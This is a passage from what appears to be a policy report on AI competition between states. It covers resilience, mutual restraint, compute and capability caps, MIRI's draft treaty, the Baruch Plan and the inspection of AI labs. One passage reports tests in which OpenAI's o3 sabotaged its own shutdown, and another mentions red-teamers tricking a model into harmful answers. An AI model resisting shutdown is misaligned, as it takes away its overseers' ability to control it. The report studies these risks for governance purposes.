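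A gradual change can serve as a red line if both sides can measure it and have agreed on a number. A driver's blood alcohol rises smoothly, but the law can set a limit because police can measure it with a device that courts trust. The ABM Treaty's limit of 100 interceptors was also somewhat arbitrary, but each side could count the other's from space. Automated AI research does not currently meet these conditions. METR had 11 weeks and far better access than any foreign government could expect, yet its estimates of the acceleration ranged from almost none to nearly a tripling.

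Mazarr is more hopeful about gradual change. If superintelligence arrives through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, there may be no clear moment to attack, but there may also be no moment when one country suddenly gains complete control. METR's findings support only part of this. The change at Anthropic was gradual, but the company was speeding up and outsiders could not see most of the change, so a rival might still suddenly discover a large gap.

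MIRI would move the line to things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories and the amount of compute in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that better transparency could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. Such lines would be much easier to monitor, but they would also restrict data centers that serve hospitals, businesses and ordinary users. A government that threatened to enforce them would have to accept the same limits on its own companies. Otherwise, its rival would have little reason to believe the purpose was safety.

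## Resilience and mutual restraint as alternatives to sabotage

Governments that threaten sabotage hope to keep a rival from getting far ahead in AI. Several researchers at RAND assume instead that one country may well get ahead, and ask how the other could survive that. A government that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to attack, and less reason to neglect safety in order to catch up.

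### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear planning, a country rides out an attack if it absorbs it and retaliates afterward, instead of launching its missiles as soon as its radars detect incoming warheads. In the 1950s the United States could not count on being able to retaliate after an attack, because its bombers stood on a limited number of exposed bases. From the early 1960s it also had missiles in submarines and concrete silos. A president could then wait to find out whether a warning was real, and Soviet leaders had less to gain from a surprise attack.

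Frelinger and Mueller draw on this history in their "AGI Rideout" strategy of April 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do many important tasks at least as well as people. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly. The strategy's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep American leaders' options open. It does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

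An AI ecosystem includes data centers, their power supply, chips, model weights and skilled staff. The data centers are easy to hit. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also describes attacks in the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so their strikes are not evidence that a government would start a war to destroy a data center.

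Spreading computing over many sites makes a decisive attack much harder. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of destroying any data center it targets. A country with all its AI computing at one site has an even chance of losing everything. If it spreads the same computing over ten sites, it still loses half on average, but the chance of losing everything falls to about one in 1,000, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently. After an attack, a dispersed country might have to stop training frontier models, but it could still run its finished ones at the surviving sites.

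Resilience also means keeping spies and saboteurs out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that would run finished models and protect them from the most capable foreign states. The facilities would divide their systems into separate compartments and connect them through data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. RAND considers this possible with proven technology and recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response.

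Resilience deters attacks by reducing what an attacker can gain, which is called deterrence by denial. It also gives a country less to fear from its rival's progress. In the earlier three-period example, a declining state attacked only if its rival's breakthrough would cut the value of a later war below 0.1 per period. A country whose armed forces, power grid and data centers can withstand AI-enabled attacks keeps that value higher, so it has less reason to attack now.

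However, resilience reassures only the country that invests in it. American resilience would make American leaders less worried about a Chinese lead in AI, but it would not protect China against an American lead. The nuclear standoff became more stable once both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike. By the same reasoning, Washington should be glad if China protects its power stations and nuclear forces against AI-enabled attacks.

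Companies would have to do much of the work, because they own the data centers. They would need spare capacity, backup power, copies of model weights at other sites, and protection for key staff. The government would have to develop the military countermeasures, share intelligence about threats, and decide which facilities the country cannot do without.

### A promise not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, proposes supplementing resilience with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. MAIM, by contrast, relies on the threat of such attacks. Both countries would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, to avoid appearing to want to subjugate others. Washington could write its pledge into official doctrine and support it with public assurances and openness about its posture.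 The two governments could also coordinate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

Under this proposal, which Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium", both countries could keep developing AI. The United States would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and would try to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programs. Spying on them could undermine the pledge, because a spy who has broken into a laboratory's network can often damage it, and the laboratory cannot tell whether the spy intends to watch or to do damage.

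Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so the proposal centers on resilience. This includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure and preparing society to keep functioning during disruptions. Each country would also keep the ability to retaliate by many means. Each could believe the other's pledge mainly because breaking it would achieve little and invite retaliation.

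Without such protection, the two countries may have more reason to break the pledge than to keep it. Root (2026) uses several games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to study how countries in the race are likely to act and what could lead them to cooperate. If the pledge is in effect a one-time prisoner's dilemma, each country has reason to break it.

Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose that in each round both countries get 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 5. Suppose a single betrayal ends cooperation for good. The betrayer gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so a country does best to keep its pledge if it expects at least one more round on average. Leaders may expect less than that if they think a breakthrough will soon settle the competition.

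### Promises by the country in the lead

Mazarr's pledge not to attack is hardest to keep for the country that is behind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the promise the leading country would have to make, which is not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could. They write about American promises and name two obstacles. The penalty for breaking the promise may seem large today but trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The leaders who made the promise may also change their minds, or lose office to people who never agreed with it.

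Spending money to show goodwill would not help. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack while it builds its lead, so it would be willing to spend the same amount. There has to be a penalty for breaking the promise. In Patell and Guest's formal model, an aggressive leader keeps the promise only if that penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominating the rival. Damage to a country's reputation is one such penalty, but a dominant country might not care much about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

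Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. Congress could insist on being consulted before the United States strikes first, including by covert action. The documents that specify how American models should behave could require them to respect other countries' sovereignty, although developers cannot yet guarantee that models will comply. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.

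A more speculative idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. Americans could use the chips over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This would reverse Washington's recent policy of tightening control over where advanced chips go. The chips might also be less safe there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

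The leader's promise becomes more useful if the rival is unsure of the danger. In the model, a rival loses c if it starts a preventive war and V if the leader comes to dominate it. It holds back if it thinks the chance of domination is at most c/V. If c is 30 and V is 100, the limit is 30 percent. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that the United States would exploit a decisive advantage. If they are certain that it will have one, they attack. But if they see only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it first if it is, the overall risk of domination falls to 20 percent and they wait. The prospect of nuclear war raises c and therefore the limit.

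Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of such promises is to protect the United States from a very damaging war. Some Americans would call the promises an undue concession, but Patell and Guest reply that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this reduced its ability to win.

### Resilience as a source of advantage

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could help a country win the AI competition. A government may otherwise hesitate to spend on resilience while its rival spends on better models. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because failures combine in ways that designers cannot foresee. AI agents act quickly and unpredictably,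 and companies are adding them to systems that were already complex.

Jackson adopts Jeffrey Ding's distinction between the sprint to develop advanced AI and the marathon of using it. In the marathon, a country's success depends on its net benefit, the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson describes four scenarios, comparing AI incidents to fires:

1. Fires are small and mostly local, and AI's benefits far exceed their cost.
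2. Larger or more frequent fires use up most of the benefits.
3. Wildfires spread between companies and countries, and cost slightly more than AI brings in.
4. A firestorm causes damage far greater than the benefits, though short of human extinction, and some companies or states may not survive.

In the second and third scenarios, Jackson compares the winner of the sprint with a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5 percent lower costs from AI incidents. In both, the runner-up eventually pulls ahead.

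This depends heavily on the scenario. Suppose AI brings each country 100 a year, the winner starts five years earlier, and incidents cost the runner-up 5% less than the winner. In the second scenario, incidents cost the winner 95 a year, so it gains 5 a year while the runner-up gains 9.75 and overtakes it a little over ten years after the winner started. In the third, incidents cost the winner 102 a year, so it loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1. In the first, they cost the winner only 20 a year, so it gains 80 a year while the runner-up gains 81, and catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson thinks the incidents seen so far fit the first scenario best, so the case for resilience as an advantage rests mainly on the expectation that accidents will get worse.

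The measures are mostly ordinary precautions. Companies can limit how fast an agent acts and what it can access, and keep a way to shut it off. Power and water companies can preserve the ability to operate without AI. Data center operators can develop ways to stop one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off other customers. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) likewise finds that American critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

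### If the lead is large and fast

RAND describes two views of how long an early lead could last. One is that rivals will invest and imitate, as they did with earlier technologies, so the lead will eventually shrink. The other is that AGI may let the leader make its position permanent. Resilience and restraint are much easier to defend on the first view.

Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress, and adds that even a brilliant discovery needs testing and manufacturing before it increases a country's power. Mazarr concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change this, but expects resilience to absorb some of the shock. Jackson's comparison also assumes that both countries get the same benefits from AI. In the second scenario, the runner-up would never catch up if the winner's benefits were more than about 5 percent higher.

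Frelinger and Mueller intend their strategy to work whatever course AI takes, but countermeasures have to keep pace with the threat. Suppose a rival develops a new kind of attack every six months and the defender needs a year to counter each one. At any given time, there are two attacks the defender can't yet stop. If automated research lets the rival develop one every month, that number rises to 12, unless the defender's own AI also speeds up its countermeasures. Resilience therefore requires staying fairly close to the leader in AI. The main exception is a secure nuclear force, which can deter an attack without matching every new weapon.

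### Protection that looks like preparation

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against protecting AI projects too well, because rivals who cannot sabotage a project may fear it more. The comparison with missile silos is weak on this point because a silo protects a country's ability to retaliate, while a hardened data center may protect a project that a rival believes could disarm it. Construction also takes years, so the rival could see its chance to intervene disappearing and decide to act before it is finished.

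Mazarr proposes combining protection with pledges and openness. Protection and openness can conflict, because security that keeps spies out of a facility also hides what happens inside. A government could reduce suspicion by starting with protections that threaten nobody, such as manual controls for the power grid and backup computing for hospitals. An underground site large enough to train the next frontier model looks much more like a bid for dominance. Sites that run finished models fall in between, because they could serve the public or carry out automated research.

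### Costs and who would pay them

Jackson puts American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If protection added 5 percent, it would cost $10 billion for every $200 billion invested. Dispersed sites would also need extra staff and network connections, and spare chips held for an emergency earn nothing. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, but spending money and engineers' time on protection leaves less of both for improving models.

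Companies will probably spend too little on precautions on their own. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and saves it $8 million in expected losses, while saving its customers and neighbors another $30 million. The country would gain $28 million overall, but the company would lose $2 million. Jackson adds a weakest-link problem, in which a company sees little point in being careful because a careless one connected to the same networks may still cause it harm.

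Insurance can reward precautions if insurers can estimate the risk. After September 11, 2001, many feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they could not estimate its risk, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses. Jackson expects AI incidents to be similarly hard to price, so taxpayers may have to pay for some of the protection or damage.

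### What each approach assumes

| | Warning time | Size of the lead | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Enough to detect a dangerous project and stop it | Small enough that the leader cannot yet block an attack | Each side believes that the other will spare projects that pose no threat |
| Resilience | Little before an attack, but years to prepare | Small enough that countermeasures and retaliation still work | Almost none |
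| Restraint | Enough to respond if the other side breaks its promise | Small or temporary enough that the leader still fears the penalty for breaking its promise | Enough to make an attack seem riskier than waiting |

Resilience requires the least cooperation from rivals, because a country can start building it alone. It also works well with mutual restraint, since a country risks less by accepting a rival's promise if it can survive the rival breaking it. Both are hard to combine with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable and governments remaining willing to attack them. Governments have to choose between these approaches early, because companies cannot quickly move or harden the large data centers they are building now.

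## What an agreement could limit, and whether states would accept it

Unlike resilience, a negotiated limit requires a country to give up something it could build or do, and its rival must be able to tell that it has. Negotiators would first have to choose what to limit. The options differ in how easily inspectors could count them, whom the limit would bind and how quickly it would go out of date.

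### What to limit

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. An agreement could cap how many each country owns or how many may work together at one site. It would bind chipmakers, data center owners and the governments that license exports. A cap on the number of chips would weaken as chips get faster, so negotiators would do better to cap total computing speed, measured in units such as the speed of one Nvidia H100.

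A limit on training compute would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It would bind only the few developers of the largest models, and their customers could keep using existing ones. But developers find better training methods every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. They also improve results by running a finished model longer on a problem, which a cap on training would not cover.

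Governments could instead limit what models can do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives as examples models that can copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level or do a large share of today's mental work. Such a limit would apply to any developer, however little compute it used, so better training methods would not weaken it. Test results would go out of date, though, because developers often find ways to get more out of a model after testing it. Nobody has yet defined capability levels that a determined cheat could not get around. A developer also has to build a model before testing it, and by then any dangerous ability already exists.

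An agreement on automated AI research might cap the share of research tasks that AI systems do, or the compute they use for experiments. It would bind a handful of companies, most of them American. The share of tasks is a poor measure, since even Anthropic could not say exactly how much AI was speeding up its research, and any fixed share would soon lose its meaning as the tasks changed. Compute for experiments is easier to measure, but chips used for experiments can be serving customers an hour later.

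A limit on the spread of dangerous models would keep them away from terrorists and criminals. Governments could forbid companies to publish a model's weights if tests show that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and could require companies to protect those weights from theft. The ban on publication would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The limit would become less effective as training became cheaper, since a group that cannot download a model may eventually be able to train its own.

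Governments could also ban particular uses of AI, such as AI-assisted attacks on nuclear command systems, without restricting the models themselves. This would bind armed forces and intelligence agencies, and no company would have to open its laboratory to inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, see more promise in managing behavior than in limiting capabilities when a technology is as hard to inspect as AI. A ban on an act goes out of date slowly because it does not depend on how the technology works, but the other side learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

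### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines several of these limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty for MIRI to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and other countries would join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

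The draft bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ require approval and monitoring, and further training of existing models may use at most 10²³. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times the 10²⁴ limit by Epoch AI's estimate, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that limit. People could keep using current models.

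Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. This limit is about one forty-seventh of the threshold in the American chip rule of November 2026. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in only 18 days, so an owner could cross it unnoticed. Reaching the ban at 10²⁴ operations would take about five years, which is too slow for a secret project.

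The draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without permission. To hold capability steady for five years, governments would have to lower the ceiling on operations by a factor of 243, and they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft would therefore stop research into better training methods and limit developers of mid-sized models to methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

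The treaty's proponents concede that it would mean forgoing benefits, ending the United States' lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and giving governments powers they could abuse. They consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues believed the draft would work if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that delay would weaken it. The draft relies on limiting training because no model at the time seemed able to cause a catastrophe or automate much AI research. If one could, governments would also have to control how people run finished models, which requires more intrusive checks. By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, so a new draft would probably have to cover running models as well.

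In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a smaller first step. Governments would build an "off switch", the legal and technical means of halting dangerous AI development, without yet deciding to use it. A government that doubts the danger could accept this as insurance. But it would still have to register its chips and admit inspectors, and those requirements are much of what makes a ban hard to accept.

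### How a limit should end

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how to leave it. Finke's paper, written for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, examines this for a cap on training compute like MIRI's. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some countries with weaker AI industries stay out, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

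When to lift a cap depends on what it was for. Signatories might accept the same cap for different reasons, such as keeping AI under human control, preserving nuclear deterrence, stopping terrorists from engineering a pandemic or slowing job losses. They could later disagree about whether it had achieved its purpose. Finke looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and found none that specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should end. Their terms for ending mainly cover early withdrawal by a country.

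Finke judges possible conditions for raising or ending the cap by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which means that the condition reflects the real danger even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Next is how much sovereignty signatories keep, then verifiability, which means that all signatories can tell when the condition holds. The last is whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. Finke's ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

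| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
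| Conditions that signatories settle later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for raising the cap, but nobody can yet say how much would be enough. Finke describes a system that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to trick into harmful answers. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have raised its cap too early. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but a country that wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

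Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories could not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they had agreed on any limits. For AI, Finke would start the limits at once and leave only the conditions for raising them until later.

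A signatory could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Four months is the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data center, so if a country outside the agreement began building one, the signatories would have just enough time to leave and stay ahead. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, required two years' notice. It ended in 1936 after Japan gave that notice.

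A cap on compute alone would weaken over five years. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model at the limit after five years would be as capable as one that needed 243 times as many operations at the start. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving, so such a cap would slow development without stopping it. Extending the cap also requires agreement, so a country that wanted it to end could reject every proposal until it expired. A cap that continued by default would remove this option, but fewer countries would sign it.

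### An agency for AI

Several proposals would have a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, check compliance. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea in 2023. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

One part of the IAEA's bargain would suit AI. Countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors and enrich uranium as long as inspectors can account for the material, and AI companies could likewise keep serving customers from data centers that inspectors visit. But nuclear material is easier to supervise. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold a year, a rate that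 would reduce eight kilograms to about 33 grams in five years.

The agency's full inspections also apply only to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect almost everyone except the United States and China.

### The Baruch Plan

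In 1946 the United States offered to put its atomic technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to a UN commission on June 14. The speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium and thorium. The authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives.

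International ownership would have made cheating easier to spot. Any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to judge what it was for. A single global AI project would have the same advantage, because any other large training run would be illegal whatever its purpose.

Much of the Baruch Plan came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, with technical advice from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties that no Security Council member could veto, according to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant.

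The two governments disagreed about who should go first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Until then, the Americans would have kept their bombs while the Soviet Union had to open its territory and resources to inspection. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban on producing, possessing and using atomic weapons.

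The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, reports that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. In autumn 1946, Molotov and Stalin agreed to propose international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin had already started a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb, and the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

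Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 American officials had lost any hope they once had for the plan. Better drafting would probably not have saved it.

An AI agreement would revive the argument over which side should make the first concession. The leading country would want inspections before giving up its lead, while the country behind would want to open its laboratories only after the leader had stopped. The argument should be milder than it was over nuclear weapons, because the United States now has a lead of months rather than a monopoly, so both countries could stop at the same time.

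Zaidi and Dafoe find AI harder to control in other ways. Its dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no sign that the gains from AI level off in this way. Disarmament would also be harder to prove, because foreign observers can watch engineers dismantle a bomb, but nobody can show them that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted.

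### Why arms control is rare

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them enormous sums. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to help it attack. If no level of inspection is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they cannot make a deal, even if both would gain from it.

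Their formal model shows how much detection a deal needs. Suppose a state considers arming in secret at a cost of k. In each period, the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. S is the benefit of the deal, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. W is the value of being newly armed minus what the state would get if the deal collapsed. If we ignore a small discount for delay, the state complies when [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S is at least λ × W − k.

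With invented values of S = 20, W = 60 and k = 1, an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success requires a 17 percent chance of detection. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 44 percent. An agreement therefore needs closer inspection when a cheat can succeed quickly, and closer inspection usually reveals more.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he had no forbidden weapons programs left to hide by then but feared that the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown, would exploit what inspectors learned. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

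Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have shown how poorly prepared it was to fight. The great powers therefore reached no agreement on armies or air forces. They could still limit battleships, because these took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to reduce the risk that inspections would expose military secrets. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own plants. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors instead watched the exit of one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

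### Inspecting an AI laboratory

How severe this trade-off is for AI depends on what the agreement limits. Like a battleship in a shipyard, a large data center is hard to hide, because it takes months to build and satellites can see it. Inspectors who counted its chips would also learn how its power and cooling systems work, which could help a saboteur. But a government that knows where the building is can already threaten it, so the extra risk is modest.

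Checking a limit on research would be intrusive, like inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces. Inspectors would have to see which experiments a laboratory runs, how it divides its compute and which results it finds promising. A rival could use all of this to catch up, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Inspectors might also find undisclosed software flaws or weaknesses in cryptography, and learn how the laboratory protects its model weights. American companies would have more secrets to lose, while Chinese companies would have to worry that American inspectors were preparing sabotage.

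Capability tests fall in between. Testers need to use a model but do not always need its weights or training methods. They would learn what it can do and where it is weak, and a hostile tester could try to distill it unless the developer limited the number of questions.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in general. They studied how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so countries could admit inspectors without exposing much else. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems have many uses, and the military ones are hard to tell from the civilian ones. Almost every attempt to limit such technologies has failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same "dead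 zone".

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a project to build superintelligence would be an exception, because it would look very different from civilian AI and the economy would not depend on it. This is harder to argue now that OpenAI and Anthropic use AI for their own research and sell closely related models to customers. An inspector would find it hard to distinguish such a project from commercial AI development.

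### The case against limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that AI is an enabling capability that strengthens almost everything a country does, so treating it as a weapon to count and cap is a category error. In their view, an inspector could not see a model switch from legal work to a phishing campaign. Countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories, energy and talent, and they argue that capping these would hold back the whole economy.

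Dodge and Hochberg also think that China favors AI agreements because it is behind, and a limit would slow the United States while China caught up. They argue that American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Soviet cheating in the Cold War and to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish. The country that complied would also stop learning about the restricted technology, while the country that cheated would continue.

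Their objection draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards* (1992) argued that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on meaningful limits. A 2026 paper from Dodge's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy, adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. Cooperation can also spread dangerous technology. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, countries received nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to unilaterally deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

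Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody could cap AI as a whole, but a cap on large-scale training is more feasible because it needs thousands of specialized chips that governments can count. They deny that computing time can be inspected or capped, yet their own policy requires Washington to know where the chips go. They argue that smuggling and cloud rentals would let states evade a treaty, but these also weaken export controls.

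They could answer that missing some chips matters more under a treaty than under export controls. Export controls that stop 80 percent of the chips still slow China down. If China hid 20 percent of its chips while under a treaty, it might be able to train a model that American companies had agreed not to build. A treaty therefore needs a more complete count of chips than export controls do.

Defenders of limits answer the argument about the follower by saying that an accident with very powerful AI would harm both countries, whoever was ahead. Katzke and Futerman think this gives rivals a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the country believes the chance that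 its rival will also hold back is above two-thirds, and inspections would have to provide that confidence.

This reply works only if leaders take the danger seriously. Dodge and Hochberg seem to. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when explicitly told to allow it, and they call control over the spread of such technology extremely important. Yet they recommend going as fast as possible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, similarly expected states to accept less burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until the risks became more pressing.

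Whether a limit favors the follower also depends on what it restricts. A general cap on compute would favor China, as MIRI concedes, because it would let China catch up to the cap and then hold both countries there. Limits on automated research would also fall mainly on American companies. But a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, so negotiators could offer restraint on automated research in exchange for restraint on open weights.

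The record of cheating is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons program, which Boris Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. The treaty had no inspections, and Fujimoto and Benz see parallels with AI because decades of talks have failed to produce a formal way to verify compliance with the convention. But American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk before it was useful, and inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy their missiles under the INF Treaty. Cheating is therefore a strong objection to limits on research, which a small laboratory could break unseen, and a weaker objection to limits on very large data centers.

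Narrow limits avoid most of the economic objection. A rule against publishing models that can help make biological weapons would barely slow growth, and neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. But the rule would not reassure a government that fears its rival's superintelligence. Limits on automated research and very large training runs could ease this fear, but they would require the leading state to give up the most, and limits on research would also require the most revealing inspections. For these limits, Gray's political objection remains the hardest to answer.

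But political conditions can change. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, discussed in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible. The INF talks collapsed in 1983. They resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and produced a treaty in 1987.

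## How compliance could be checked

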